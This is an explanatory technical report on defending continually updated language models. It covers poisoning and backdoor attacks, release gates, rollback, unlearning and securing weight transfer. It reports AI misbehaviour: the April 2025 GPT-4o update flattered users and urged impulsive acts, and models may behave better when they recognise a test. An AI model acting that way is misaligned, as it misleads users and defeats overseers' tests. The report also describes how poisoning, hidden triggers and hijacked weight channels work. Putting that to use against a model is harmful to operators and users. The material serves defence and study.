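In a yes-or-no task where the sign of the output gives the answer, an attacker who wants every answer reversed changes the student's weights to 1 − 2*d* times the correct ones. At *d* = 0.49 the weights are only 2 per cent of their correct size, but every sign is still right, so accuracy is 100 per cent. At *d* = 0.51 every answer is wrong. Accuracy collapses at *C* = 1, the critical attack strength, although *d* changes smoothly. In this example, an operator who tracked the size of the outputs would notice the attack long before one who tracked accuracy.

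The critical strength depends on *C*, which describes the attacker's costs, so an operator can't look it up as a safety limit. The operator has more control over how much of the data the attacker reaches. If the attacker reaches only a fraction *ρ* of each large batch, *C* becomes *C*/*ρ* in the formula. With *ρ* = 0.1, reversing the answers takes ten times the strength, and each altered label would have to be nine times as large as the correct one, with the opposite sign. If the operator rejects labels beyond the attacker's target (*a* > 1), the student can move at most 10 per cent of the way to that target.

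Clean data works so well here because, unlike most of the honest feedback in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, it contains the right answers to the questions the attacker is corrupting. An operator who dilutes suspect data should therefore use trusted examples on the same subjects.

Batch size matters only if the attacker applies the same *a* to every example in a batch. At *C* = 1, such an attacker reaches *d* = 0.75 with one example per batch, 0.55 with ten and 0.5 with very large batches. An attacker who tailors the change to each example reaches 0.75 at any batch size. This attacker looks only one step ahead. Zhang and colleagues found that a greedy rule of this kind performed poorly, but Margiotta and colleagues found that it did nearly as well as an attacker with full knowledge of the future, provided that it gave enough weight to the damage at the next step.

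The sharp fall in accuracy also appeared in their tests on real images, which used a logistic regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, and two larger networks on photographs of cats and dogs. Only the last layer of the larger networks was learning. Nobody has looked for such a threshold in a language model that updates all its weights, where different behaviours might fail at different points.

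An attacker can also prepare a collapse in advance. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, start from the effect of one small update on the loss that the model has on test data:

change in test loss ≈ −*β* · (*g*_test · *g*_batch)

Here *β* is the step size, and *g*_test and *g*_batch are the gradients on the test data and the training batch. Normally the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, so their product is positive and the loss falls. The attacker uses many small updates to move the model to a point where its accuracy is still normal but this product is strongly negative for a particular later batch. Training on that batch makes the model much worse.

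The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and it reached 83.38 per cent accuracy after 20,000 clean steps. After 1,000 poisoned steps, its accuracy was still 82.09 per cent, but one further update, on a clean batch, cut it to 27.66 per cent. Without those 1,000 steps to prepare the model, a single poisoned batch cut accuracy only to 72.07 per cent.

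In this experiment the attacker altered the gradients themselves, which is possible in federated learning, where many devices train locally and send their updates to a central server. When the attacker could alter only the training images, the final update lowered accuracy by about 3 to 12 percentage points. With only a tenth of each batch altered, one version of the attack still cut accuracy from 81.37 to 75.14 per cent in a single step.

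Limiting the size of each gradient worked if the limit was tight enough. Accuracy fell to 27.66 per cent with a limit of 10, but stayed at 69.54 per cent with a limit of 1 and 80.98 per cent with a limit of 0.1. Tight limits also slowed learning from honest data. A release gate would catch a model with 27.66 per cent accuracy before users received it, but the previous checkpoint would already be fragile, so the operator would have to go back to a version from before the preparation began.

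### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a given amount of damage. Earlier certificates covered attackers who poison a dataset once, before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to attackers who watch the model as it learns and adapt their attack.

They assume that each example is bad with a fixed probability *ε*, and that the attacker must choose bad examples from a bounded set. Within those limits, the attacker may know everything about the model and its history. The certificate limits the long-run average of the damage ℓ(*θ*). To calculate it, the defender picks any function *λ*(*θ*) and finds the largest possible value *M* of

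ℓ(*θ*) + E[*λ*(*θ*′)] − *λ*(*θ*)

over all weights *θ* and all permitted bad examples. Here *θ*′ is the weight after the next update, and E is the average over chance. The damage at each step is then at most *M* + *λ*(*θ*) − E[*λ*(*θ*′)]. When the defender adds this up over many steps, each *λ* cancels against the one from the next step. Only the first and last remain, and they become negligible in a long average, so the average damage is at most *M*.

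For the running average, we can use *θ* itself as the measure of damage, and *λ*(*θ*) = *θ*/*η* is a good choice. The expression then reduces to the average input, so *M* is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, or 0.06 with clipping. Even an attacker who watches *θ* and chooses each input in response can't do more damage than this in the long run. A useful *λ* is much harder to find for larger models.

The certificate doesn't cover the burst of 50 bad inputs because it assumes that each input is bad independently of the others. If that probability is 2 per cent, the chance of 50 in a row is about 10⁻⁸⁵, but a real attacker can send them together. Shuffling the inputs makes the independence assumption more realistic. A limit on the long-run average also permits brief periods of severe damage, which might be all an attacker needs.

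Bose and colleagues used their certificates to choose the step size and the strength of the penalty on large weights, balancing performance on clean data against the worst case. In image classification tests with 1 to 5 per cent of examples poisoned, no attack they tried exceeded the certified limit.

They also tested reward learning, in which a model learns to predict how people will rate an answer. The ratings came from HelpSteer, a public dataset for training helpful assistants. The language model BERT converted each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a linear model predicted the rating from those numbers. Poorly chosen settings left the reward model open to attack, and better settings lowered its certified worst case.

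This is the closest these guarantees come to covering a modern language model, and they are still far from doing so. The certificate covers only a linear layer, and the researchers leave deep networks to future work. It also does not cover a language model later trained on the predicted ratings, and such training may favour exactly the answers that the reward model overrates. The defender must also decide in advance which damage to measure. A limit on average error could miss a change as narrow as the insecure code in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments.

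### Poisoning a sequence of tasks

Continual learning trains a model on one task after another, often without keeping the old data. To stop the model from forgetting earlier tasks, many methods penalise movement away from the previous weights. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse methods that choose the new weights *w* to minimise

loss on the current task + ½ (*w* − *w*ₜ₋₁)ᵀ *H*ₜ (*w* − *w*ₜ₋₁)

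The matrix *H*ₜ sets how strongly the method limits changes to the weights in each direction. Hu and Duan ask when the error is certain to shrink to zero as the number of tasks grows. They call an attack frequent if it poisons a constant share of the tasks, and infrequent if the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed however long training lasts. They also distinguish changes to the data that average out to zero from those that don't.

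| Frequency | Size of each attack | Average shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Limited | Yes | No guarantee |
| Frequent | Unlimited | Yes or no | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unlimited | Yes or no | Error shrinks to zero |
| Frequent | Limited | No | Error shrinks to zero |

The running average behaves similarly. A constant 2 per cent of bad inputs holds *θ* at 0.2 for as long as they continue, but the effect of a single burst fades. "No guarantee" means that, for some problems, no method of this type is certain to bring the error to zero. It doesn't mean that every such attack succeeds, and a small permanent error may still be acceptable.

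For infrequent attacks, the guarantee depends on detecting and discarding poisoned tasks. This is hard because a large change in the weights may come from a poisoned task spoiling a good model or a clean task repairing a poisoned one. Hu and Duan's method combines the last two updates into a score that cancels the influence of everything before them, and discards both updates if the score is unusually high. With *K* poisoned tasks out of *T*, the remaining error is at most proportional to *K*²/*T*, so doubling the number of poisoned tasks can quadruple the error.

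They tested this on image recognition, poisoning 10 of 100 tasks. One test trained only a linear layer added to a large pretrained network, and the other trained a small network from scratch. The method flagged every attack in both. With the pretrained network, accuracy barely changed during the attacks, so monitoring accuracy alone wouldn't have revealed them.

The proofs cover fewer cases than the tests because they assume linear regression, the same correct weights for every task, and an attacker who changes only the labels. The method is also hard to apply to language models because it stores matrices with one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with eight billion weights, each matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Keeping only the diagonal reduces this to eight billion, but nobody has shown that the detector still works on a language model in that form.

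An attacker can harm a model that learns tasks in sequence by changing the data for just one task, without access to the model. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) show this in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, using ordinary image distortions such as blur. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and distorted every image of one class in the third task. The model could then separate the two classes by the distortion and learn little about the objects themselves. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, without and then with the attack.

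| Classes tested | All classes trained together | Tasks trained one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1 and 2 | 93.4 → 93.8 | 62.3 → 43.8 |
| Task 3 (poisoned) | 93.6 → 46.2 | 50.2 → 41.9 |
| Tasks 4 and 5 | 92.4 → 92.7 | 63.9 → 50.2 |

The damage stayed within the poisoned task when the model trained on all classes together, but when it trained on one task at a time, the same images damaged what it had learned before and after. The attack does need heavy poisoning within its task. In tests on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of ten, distorting 80 per cent of the images in the chosen classes did much less harm than distorting all of them.

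Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a checkpoint before each task and measuring how much training changes the network's internal signals. If the change grows faster from layer to layer than it did for an early, clean task, the operator restores the checkpoint and skips the task. The method caught 80 per cent of attacks that distorted every class in a task and 60 per cent of those that distorted half the classes.

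The detector also raised many false alarms. Only 8 per cent of the test tasks were poisoned, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right for 92 per cent of tasks. This one was right for 92.3 per cent with the easier attack. The figures imply that, out of 100 tasks, the operator would discard about six poisoned and six clean ones with the easier attack, and about five poisoned and eleven clean ones with the harder attack.

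Both groups found that keeping some old, clean examples for later training helps against an attack on one or a few tasks. But in Hu and Duan's tests of frequent attacks, a method that relied on stored examples did much worse than methods that penalised changes to the model. An operator who expects both kinds of attack has reason to combine stored examples with such a penalty.

### Models that adapt to unlabelled inputs

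Some models adapt to the inputs they receive, without labels or ratings. This is called test-time adaptation, and it helps when conditions change, such as when fog obscures a camera's view. The model may recalculate its normalisation statistics from the current batch, or adjust its weights to make its predictions more confident. If a batch contains inputs from several users, each user can affect the others' results.

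In a batch-normalisation layer, an attacker's data can change how the model processes another user's input. The layer subtracts the batch's mean from each signal and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. If honest signals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an honest user's signal of 1 is still 1 after normalisation. If an attacker then supplies a fifth of the batch, with signals of 10, the mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to about 4.1. The honest user's signal becomes (1 − 2)/4.1, or about −0.24, so it changes sign although the user's input is the same.

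Earlier targeted attacks of this kind pushed a whole class of inputs towards the attacker's label, which is conspicuous because the label suddenly appears far too often. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that redirects only inputs carrying a chosen trigger, such as a sticker on an object in view of another user's camera. The attacker has a copy of the original model but doesn't know how the service adapts it and can't see other users' inputs. The attacker's inputs must land in the same batch as the victim's.

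In tests on three standard collections of distorted images, the attack succeeded on about 90 per cent of triggered inputs, while the overall pattern of predictions stayed close to normal. This makes the attack harder to detect, because the operator of such a system has no correct labels to check against and the pattern of predictions is one of the few things it can monitor. Staying hidden made the attack harder, because in 99.9 per cent of the steps used to design it, the change that would help it succeed conflicted with the change that would keep predictions normal.

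The most direct defence is to adapt the model separately for each customer, so that an attacker's inputs affect only the attacker's own results. But a customer who sends few inputs provides too little data for the model to adapt well. Most large language models have no batch statistics to disturb, but one that adjusted shared weights in response to users' prompts would still let one user affect another.

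Separation also fails if the operator later merges the adapted models. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies a federated system in which each device adapts to its own inputs and a server averages the resulting updates. The attacker controls one device and sees only the shared model the server sends out. Poisoned inputs on that device corrupt its update, and averaging spreads the damage to the other devices. In tests on distorted images, compromised devices substantially reduced the accuracy of uncompromised ones, even though the attack kept its updates within normal size limits.

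## Testing updates before release and undoing bad ones

Caps, clipping and robust losses limit the damage poisoned data can do, but none of them guarantees that a particular update is harmless. An operator therefore also needs a release gate (a set of tests that each new checkpoint must pass before users receive it) and a way to restore an earlier checkpoint if a bad one passes.

### A precedent in spam filtering

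*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studies SpamBayes, a filter that learns from the email an organisation receives. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. After training on it, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and sends legitimate messages that contain them to the spam folder. One version of the attack, using 1 per cent of the training messages, made the filter misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate mail.

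The Reject On Negative Impact defence tests each message before a spam filter learns from it. It draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new message, and compares their mistakes on the 50. It averages the results over five such trials. Adding an attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while adding ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a threshold between the two caught every attack message without a false alarm.

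The defence failed against a narrower attack that targeted one email the victim had yet to receive, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attack messages contained words the attacker expected in that email, and training on them had little effect on how the filter classified the 50 test messages.

The idea is harder to apply to a language model. SpamBayes learns by counting words, so training it twice for every message takes almost no compute, whereas each trial on a language model would need a training run and a round of tests. The new message was also one of only 21 in the filter's training set, while one conversation among thousands has an effect too small to measure. Because a language model does many more jobs than a spam filter, most planted falsehoods would resemble the narrow attack. Operators therefore test a whole update at once, which can show that something in the batch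 did harm but not which example did it.

### The stages of a gate

The first stage tests every checkpoint on a fixed set of questions with known answers. These tests take little compute, are repeatable, and catch broad damage such as a failed training run, but they miss narrow changes. Suppose ten of 500 questions ask for code that connects to a server, and an attack like the one in *LLM Hypnosis* spoils six of the ten. The total score falls by 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. On a separate test of 200 such tasks, the same attack would spoil about 120.

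This is a reason to add a second stage of targeted checks. For insecure code, the operator can have the model solve a fixed set of programming tasks and run the resulting code through an analyser that searches for known weaknesses. Planted facts are harder to find because the operator doesn't know which facts to ask about. To narrow the search, software could extract factual claims from upvoted conversations in the feedback log, ask the old and new checkpoints about each one, and send a person any claim on which their answers differ. This idea follows from how the attack works but is untested. Targeted checks also miss any harm that nobody thought to look for.

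In the third stage, called shadow traffic, the candidate model answers real users' requests, but nobody receives its answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a version that replays past conversations. Software removes the old model's answer, has the candidate write a new one and searches it for undesired behaviour. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour before release and compared them with what happened after release. Across all the models it studied, half the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, although the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

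Replayed conversations also look real to the model, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and almost all artificial ones.

According to OpenAI, the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Smaller samples miss more. An operator needs about 30,000 messages to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. Past traffic is also unlikely to contain an attacker's secret trigger phrase. Coding agents are difficult to replay because they change files and call outside services, so OpenAI has a second model imitate the responses of those tools.

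The fourth stage is a small rollout, in which the operator gives a few users the new checkpoint and compares their experience with everyone else's. This catches faults that appear only in real use, such as slow answers or failing tools. It misses harm that users enjoy or don't notice, and few notice when generated code switches off a security check. The operator should keep this group's feedback out of training until the checkpoint has passed, because otherwise feedback from a rejected model will be used to train the next one.

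The rarest problems show up only with the traffic of a full release, when users are already exposed to them. The operator therefore has to keep monitoring after release and keep the previous checkpoint ready to serve.

A two-day rollout doesn't fit into a five-hour training cycle. Cursor runs its test suites on every checkpoint, and an operator working at that pace could also put one checkpoint a day or a week through the slower stages. The operator could then fall back on the latest checkpoint that passed every stage.

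### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, passed most of a gate like this, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

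The model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, including tests of behaviour, and users in the small rollout seemed to like it. But the rollout's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to training, so the rollout was poorly suited to revealing a fault in that signal. Hostile users could exploit this overlap if their ratings counted in both training and the rollout.

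Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None named sycophancy, and the company had no release test for it, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that those rules had an entire section on the subject. OpenAI weighed good test results against a few testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

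The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night, to limit the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

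OpenAI then said that it would let behavioural problems block a release, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement, and that it would add tests for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from those tests. In a passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the sycophancy score falls from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, and early A/B tests show 69 per cent less sycophancy among free users and 75 per cent less among paying users. An A/B test could therefore measure sycophancy once somebody had defined it. OpenAI took longer to add tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot, which in May 2025 was a research topic outside the release process. A test set for it arrived with an October update that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes.

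### Losses too small to notice

Even a well-chosen test can't distinguish a small loss from chance. If a model answers a fraction *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With 500 questions and 90 per cent accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) = 0.0134, or about 1.3 points. A model that has become one point worse will therefore often score as well as its predecessor.

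Suppose every update lowers the model's score by one point. The operator raises an alarm if the score falls by more than it would in 95 per cent of comparisons between equally good models. The table gives the chance of an alarm, assuming the errors in the two scores are independent.

| Updates so far | True accuracy | Chance of an alarm, compared with the previous checkpoint | Chance of an alarm, compared with the original |
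|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 87% | 12% | 44% |
| 5 | 85% | 12% | 77% |
| 14 | 76% | 10% | over 99% |

A five-hour loop produces about fourteen updates in three days. If an operator compares each checkpoint only with the last, the model could lose 14 points in that time without any single comparison looking unusual. The operator should therefore also compare each checkpoint with a fixed baseline. The comparison with the last checkpoint is still useful because it shows when a sudden loss occurred. Like the trusted value *r* in the running average, the baseline shouldn't move automatically after each release, but a checkpoint that has passed the full gate can replace it.

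With nearly five comparisons a day, an alarm threshold of 5 per cent would produce a false alarm about every four days even if the models were equally good. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real losses, so it is better to get more information out of the test.

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) test whether a new model is worse than the old one by comparing their answers question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which is better. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the old model gets right, and *c* the number that only the new one gets right. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to count towards *b* or *c*, like a coin toss. The test calculates the probability of getting at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses.

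Suppose that, out of 500 questions, the new model fails 20 that the old one got right (*b*) and gets right 15 that the old one failed (*c*). Its score has dropped by one percentage point, but chance alone would produce a split at least this bad 25 per cent of the time, so 500 questions are still too few. Pairing does reduce the standard error, to √(*f*/*n*), where *f* is the share of questions on which the models differ and *n* is the number of questions. If *f* is 10 per cent, detecting a one-point loss four times out of five takes about 6,200 questions, compared with about 11,600 without pairing. Pairing helps more at the lower accuracies common on hard benchmarks, and Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring it overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

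The researchers tested the method on compressed versions of open models, using up to 25,282 questions, and detected a loss of only 0.3 points. They also found that rerunning an unchanged model altered the verdict on 1.3 per cent of questions, because rounding errors vary between runs. Changing the hardware or the serving software altered up to 2.8 per cent. Changed answers are therefore evidence of damage only if most of the changes are for the worse.

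Two of their other suggestions need care when the concern is poisoning. To save time, they remove questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong across ten slightly random runs. In one benchmark this removed 5,604 of 12,032 questions and kept 86 to 89 per cent of those whose verdicts had changed under compression. But a planted falsehood may well replace an answer that the model had always got right, in which case the question that would reveal it has been removed. They also suggest several ways to combine tests. Pooling all the questions works best if the loss is spread widely. Looking for the largest drop on any one test, with an allowance for having picked the largest, works best if a single skill has suffered, which is the more likely pattern with poisoning.

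Published reports seldom state the smallest regression their tests could have detected. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 performs on par with its predecessor on disallowed content and that the regressions in most categories "are not statistically significant". In a small test, even a fairly serious regression could fail to reach statistical significance.

### Scanning for hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so an attacker can plant one without changing any ordinary test result. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanners don't help because they look for hostile code in a model's files, while a backdoor consists of ordinary learned weights.

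*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built by Microsoft researchers for finding backdoors in models. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Many of the results repeat training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments that recur and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt, become unusually certain of its next words and depart from its normal answer. The scanner then checks whether the ten best candidates change the model's behaviour.

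It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The models had at most 14 billion weights and had all learned their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written examples. A model trained by reinforcement learning on users' votes might not memorise the poisoned conversations in the same way.

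*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise, which has no fixed wording. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Because they used a single sampling setting, this tested the scanner's premise but not the whole scanner.

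Other methods examine the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identifies one of the trigger's tokens without running the model, but an attacker who knows the method can train the model to defeat it. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) correctly labelled four of five altered models as backdoored. It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it could help an investigator decide what to examine first but couldn't be used to approve a model for release.

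Frontier models can also check whether a checkpoint has been altered. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could inspect and run each checkpoint but had no other copy to compare it with. It correctly passed 96 of 103 clean checkpoints, but also passed 47 of 114 altered ones. The researchers then trained a small detector using the clues that models had relied on. It caught 91 per cent of altered checkpoints in its test set and wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of clean ones.

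At five hours per checkpoint, that error rate would mean a false alarm roughly every two days. If one checkpoint in a thousand were poisoned, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. A scanner with this error rate is more useful before a major release, or when an operator already suspects an attack and has to decide which old checkpoint to trust. Unlike these auditors, the operator of a learning system has every earlier version and can compare them.

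### Going back to a clean checkpoint

When monitoring reveals a poisoned model, the operator first stops the model from learning, so that no further update builds on the damage. The operator then serves an older checkpoint while investigating, and keeps the feedback log as evidence.

Next, the operator has to find the last clean checkpoint. Sycophancy in GPT-4o became clear three days after the rollout began. In a loop that produces a checkpoint every five hours, the same delay would leave about fourteen checkpoints to undo. Fourteen copies of a model with eight billion weights take up only 224 GB. If the damage appeared at one point and persisted, the operator can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat, which takes four rounds at most.

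This search can select a checkpoint that is already poisoned. The experiments on accumulative poisoning showed that a checkpoint can score normally and still be primed to collapse. If the operator can identify the attacker's accounts, it should use the training records to find their first contribution and go back to a checkpoint from before it, even if later ones pass every test. Otherwise, the last checkpoint that passed the full gate is the safer choice.

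The operator then removes the bad data and retrains on the rest. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) treats this as the ideal repair against which to judge others. Restoring the checkpoint from just before the attack and repeating the later training with clean data gives weights equivalent to those the model would have had without the attack. The repair takes more computation the more training has happened since the attack began, so early detection reduces the amount of retraining needed.

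Online learning can't fully meet that ideal. Once an attack begins, honest users are talking to poisoned checkpoints, and their conversations and ratings reflect what those models said. Removing the attacker's examples doesn't remove that influence. Replaying the honest users' conversations also trains the restored model on another model's answers, with the usual drawbacks of stale data. The operator can instead discard all data collected since the clean checkpoint and start again. That is probably better if the attack is discovered within three days, but after three months it would discard much legitimate learning.

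Replay also fails if the operator identifies only part of the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that the remaining examples teach the new model the trigger again. Since the effect of poison seems to depend more on the number of examples than on their share of the training data, removing half of them may achieve little. Excluding everything from a suspect account and from accounts that behaved like it is safer than excluding only the examples a detector flagged.

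### Removing poison without retraining

Machine unlearning is meant to repair a model with less computation than retraining. It aims to adjust the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. One common method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to raise the model's loss on the poisoned examples, which makes the model worse at reproducing what it learned from them.

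In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million weights. The conditions were generous, as each method received a list of every poisoned example and up to 10 per cent of the original training computation. No method matched retraining across the attacks.

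The results depended heavily on the kind of damage. After an attack had lowered the image classifier's general accuracy to 69.6 per cent, further training on clean data alone raised it to 86.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent that retraining achieved. The same treatment usually failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs, even though the model performed well otherwise. Gradient ascent helped the image classifier against these targeted attacks but did not help GPT-2. When used against the attack on general accuracy, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

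The researchers suggest two reasons, which they checked on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary ones, so undoing them takes more steps. They also move the weights in directions that clean data barely affects, so training on clean data does little to move them back. Most of the methods appeared to work when judged by a standard privacy test, which checks whether a model still responds to deleted examples as if it had been trained on them. An operator should instead test for the harmful behaviour itself.

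Later work mostly agrees. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning in image classifiers varied greatly with the attack's type and setting, and *Position* (2026) uses poisoning as an example of learned behaviour that often survives the removal of its source. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports more encouraging results from applying gradient ascent to a model that summarises text, with steps a tenth the size of those in fine-tuning. For about 1,000 poisoned examples, the repair takes 30 to 40 minutes on one GPU and barely changes the quality of the summaries. Every ten steps, software measures summary quality on 500 clean examples and restores the previous checkpoint if quality has dropped below 95 per cent of its original level. The method assumes that the loss on poisoned examples differs clearly from the loss on clean ones, which a careful attacker would try to prevent.

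*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, reports that with most methods each repair makes the model slightly less useful and that the losses accumulate, which would be a problem for an operator that used unlearning routinely. It also describes attacks in which someone submits poisoned data for removal so that unlearning it damages the model. An attacker who can get honest feedback flagged as poison could also damage the model this way.

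## Securing the channel that delivers new weights

After a checkpoint passes the release gate, or the operator rolls back to an older one, the weights still have to reach the servers that answer users. An attacker who controls this channel can make the servers load different weights, bypassing all the earlier defences, including feedback screening and checkpoint tests.

### How new weights reach a running server

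The simplest method is to save the checkpoint as files and have each server read them from disk. SGLang's documentation describes three ways to put new weights into a running server, which suit different arrangements of training and serving machines. If the two are separate, the weights can also go straight from one set of GPUs to the other over the network. PyTorch's *SGLangCollectiveTransport* documents one tool for doing this with SGLang. An update goes roughly as follows:

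1. The trainer opens a network address as a meeting point and sends each server a web request to join it there. Together they form a communication group, in which each process has a number, its rank. The trainer is rank 0.
2. The trainer sends a list of all the tensors (arrays of weights) in the model, with the name, number format and shape of each.
3. The trainer broadcasts the tensors one by one, and the servers receive them in the order of the list.
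4. Each server converts the tensors to the layout its GPUs need and copies them over the old weights.
5. The server clears its KV cache, because keys and values computed with the old weights don't match the new ones, and goes back to answering requests.

Broadcasting wastes capacity on large models. If eight GPUs share a model, each receives every tensor in full but keeps only an eighth of it. Newer systems send each GPU only its own part, or shard. Hao, Hegde and colleagues describe how the trainer identifies each shard in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*. At start-up, each server process runs vLLM's normal loading code on dummy tensors, which have a shape but no contents, and records every cut and rearrangement. During an update, the training machines assemble one layer at a time, repeat the recorded steps and pack the resulting slices. The servers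 then fetch the slices by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving that machine's processor.

LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* describes a similar system for SGLang, which LMSYS develops. The table gives the time per update in seconds. Both teams used H100 GPUs, but they used different numbers of machines and, for Kimi K2, different number formats, so the times are comparable only within a row.

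| Model | Weights | Engine | Broadcast | Direct transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B | 9 billion | SGLang | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | SGLang | 10.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | vLLM | 64.7 | 3.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | SGLang | 53.3 | 7.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | vLLM | – | 7.53 |

The last test used 48 machines with eight GPUs each, 32 for training and 16 for serving. The serving machines held four copies of the model, so the update moved 7.9 TB in 7.53 seconds, or about 1,050 GB a second.

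Engineers want this speed because training stops while the weights move. It would also let an attacker inside the network replace a very large model, or copy it to another machine there, in seconds. Copying it out of the data centre takes longer. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a 2 TB copy of Kimi K2 would take about 27 minutes, and a limit on outgoing traffic would make it slower. A 16 GB model with eight billion weights would take 13 seconds over the same connection.

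The transfer itself does little to verify who is taking part. PyTorch's documented settings for joining a group are addresses, ports, a rank, the size of the group, a device and a time limit. They don't include a password or certificate, so the operator has to keep outsiders off the network. The newer systems also let members leave and join during a run. Hao and colleagues shut down a serving process twice during a training run, and each time it later rejoined and received the current weights. This is useful when machines fail, but it means the operator has to check a machine's identity every time it joins.

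The direction of the transfer affects what an attacker can do. In LMSYS's design, the trainer writes into the servers' memory, so an intruder on a training machine can alter a server without running code on it. Security software that monitors the server's processor may not detect the change, because RDMA bypasses the processor. In the vLLM design, the servers read from the trainer, so an attacker posing as a server could obtain the weights, and one posing as a trainer could supply false ones.

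### The SGLang flaws of July 2026

SGLang runs in production on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to LMSYS's *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (2026). On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published note VU#281278 on six vulnerabilities in SGLang. Most could be exploited without a login. CERT/CC had tried to coordinate with SGLang's maintainers but failed, and no patch existed at the time.

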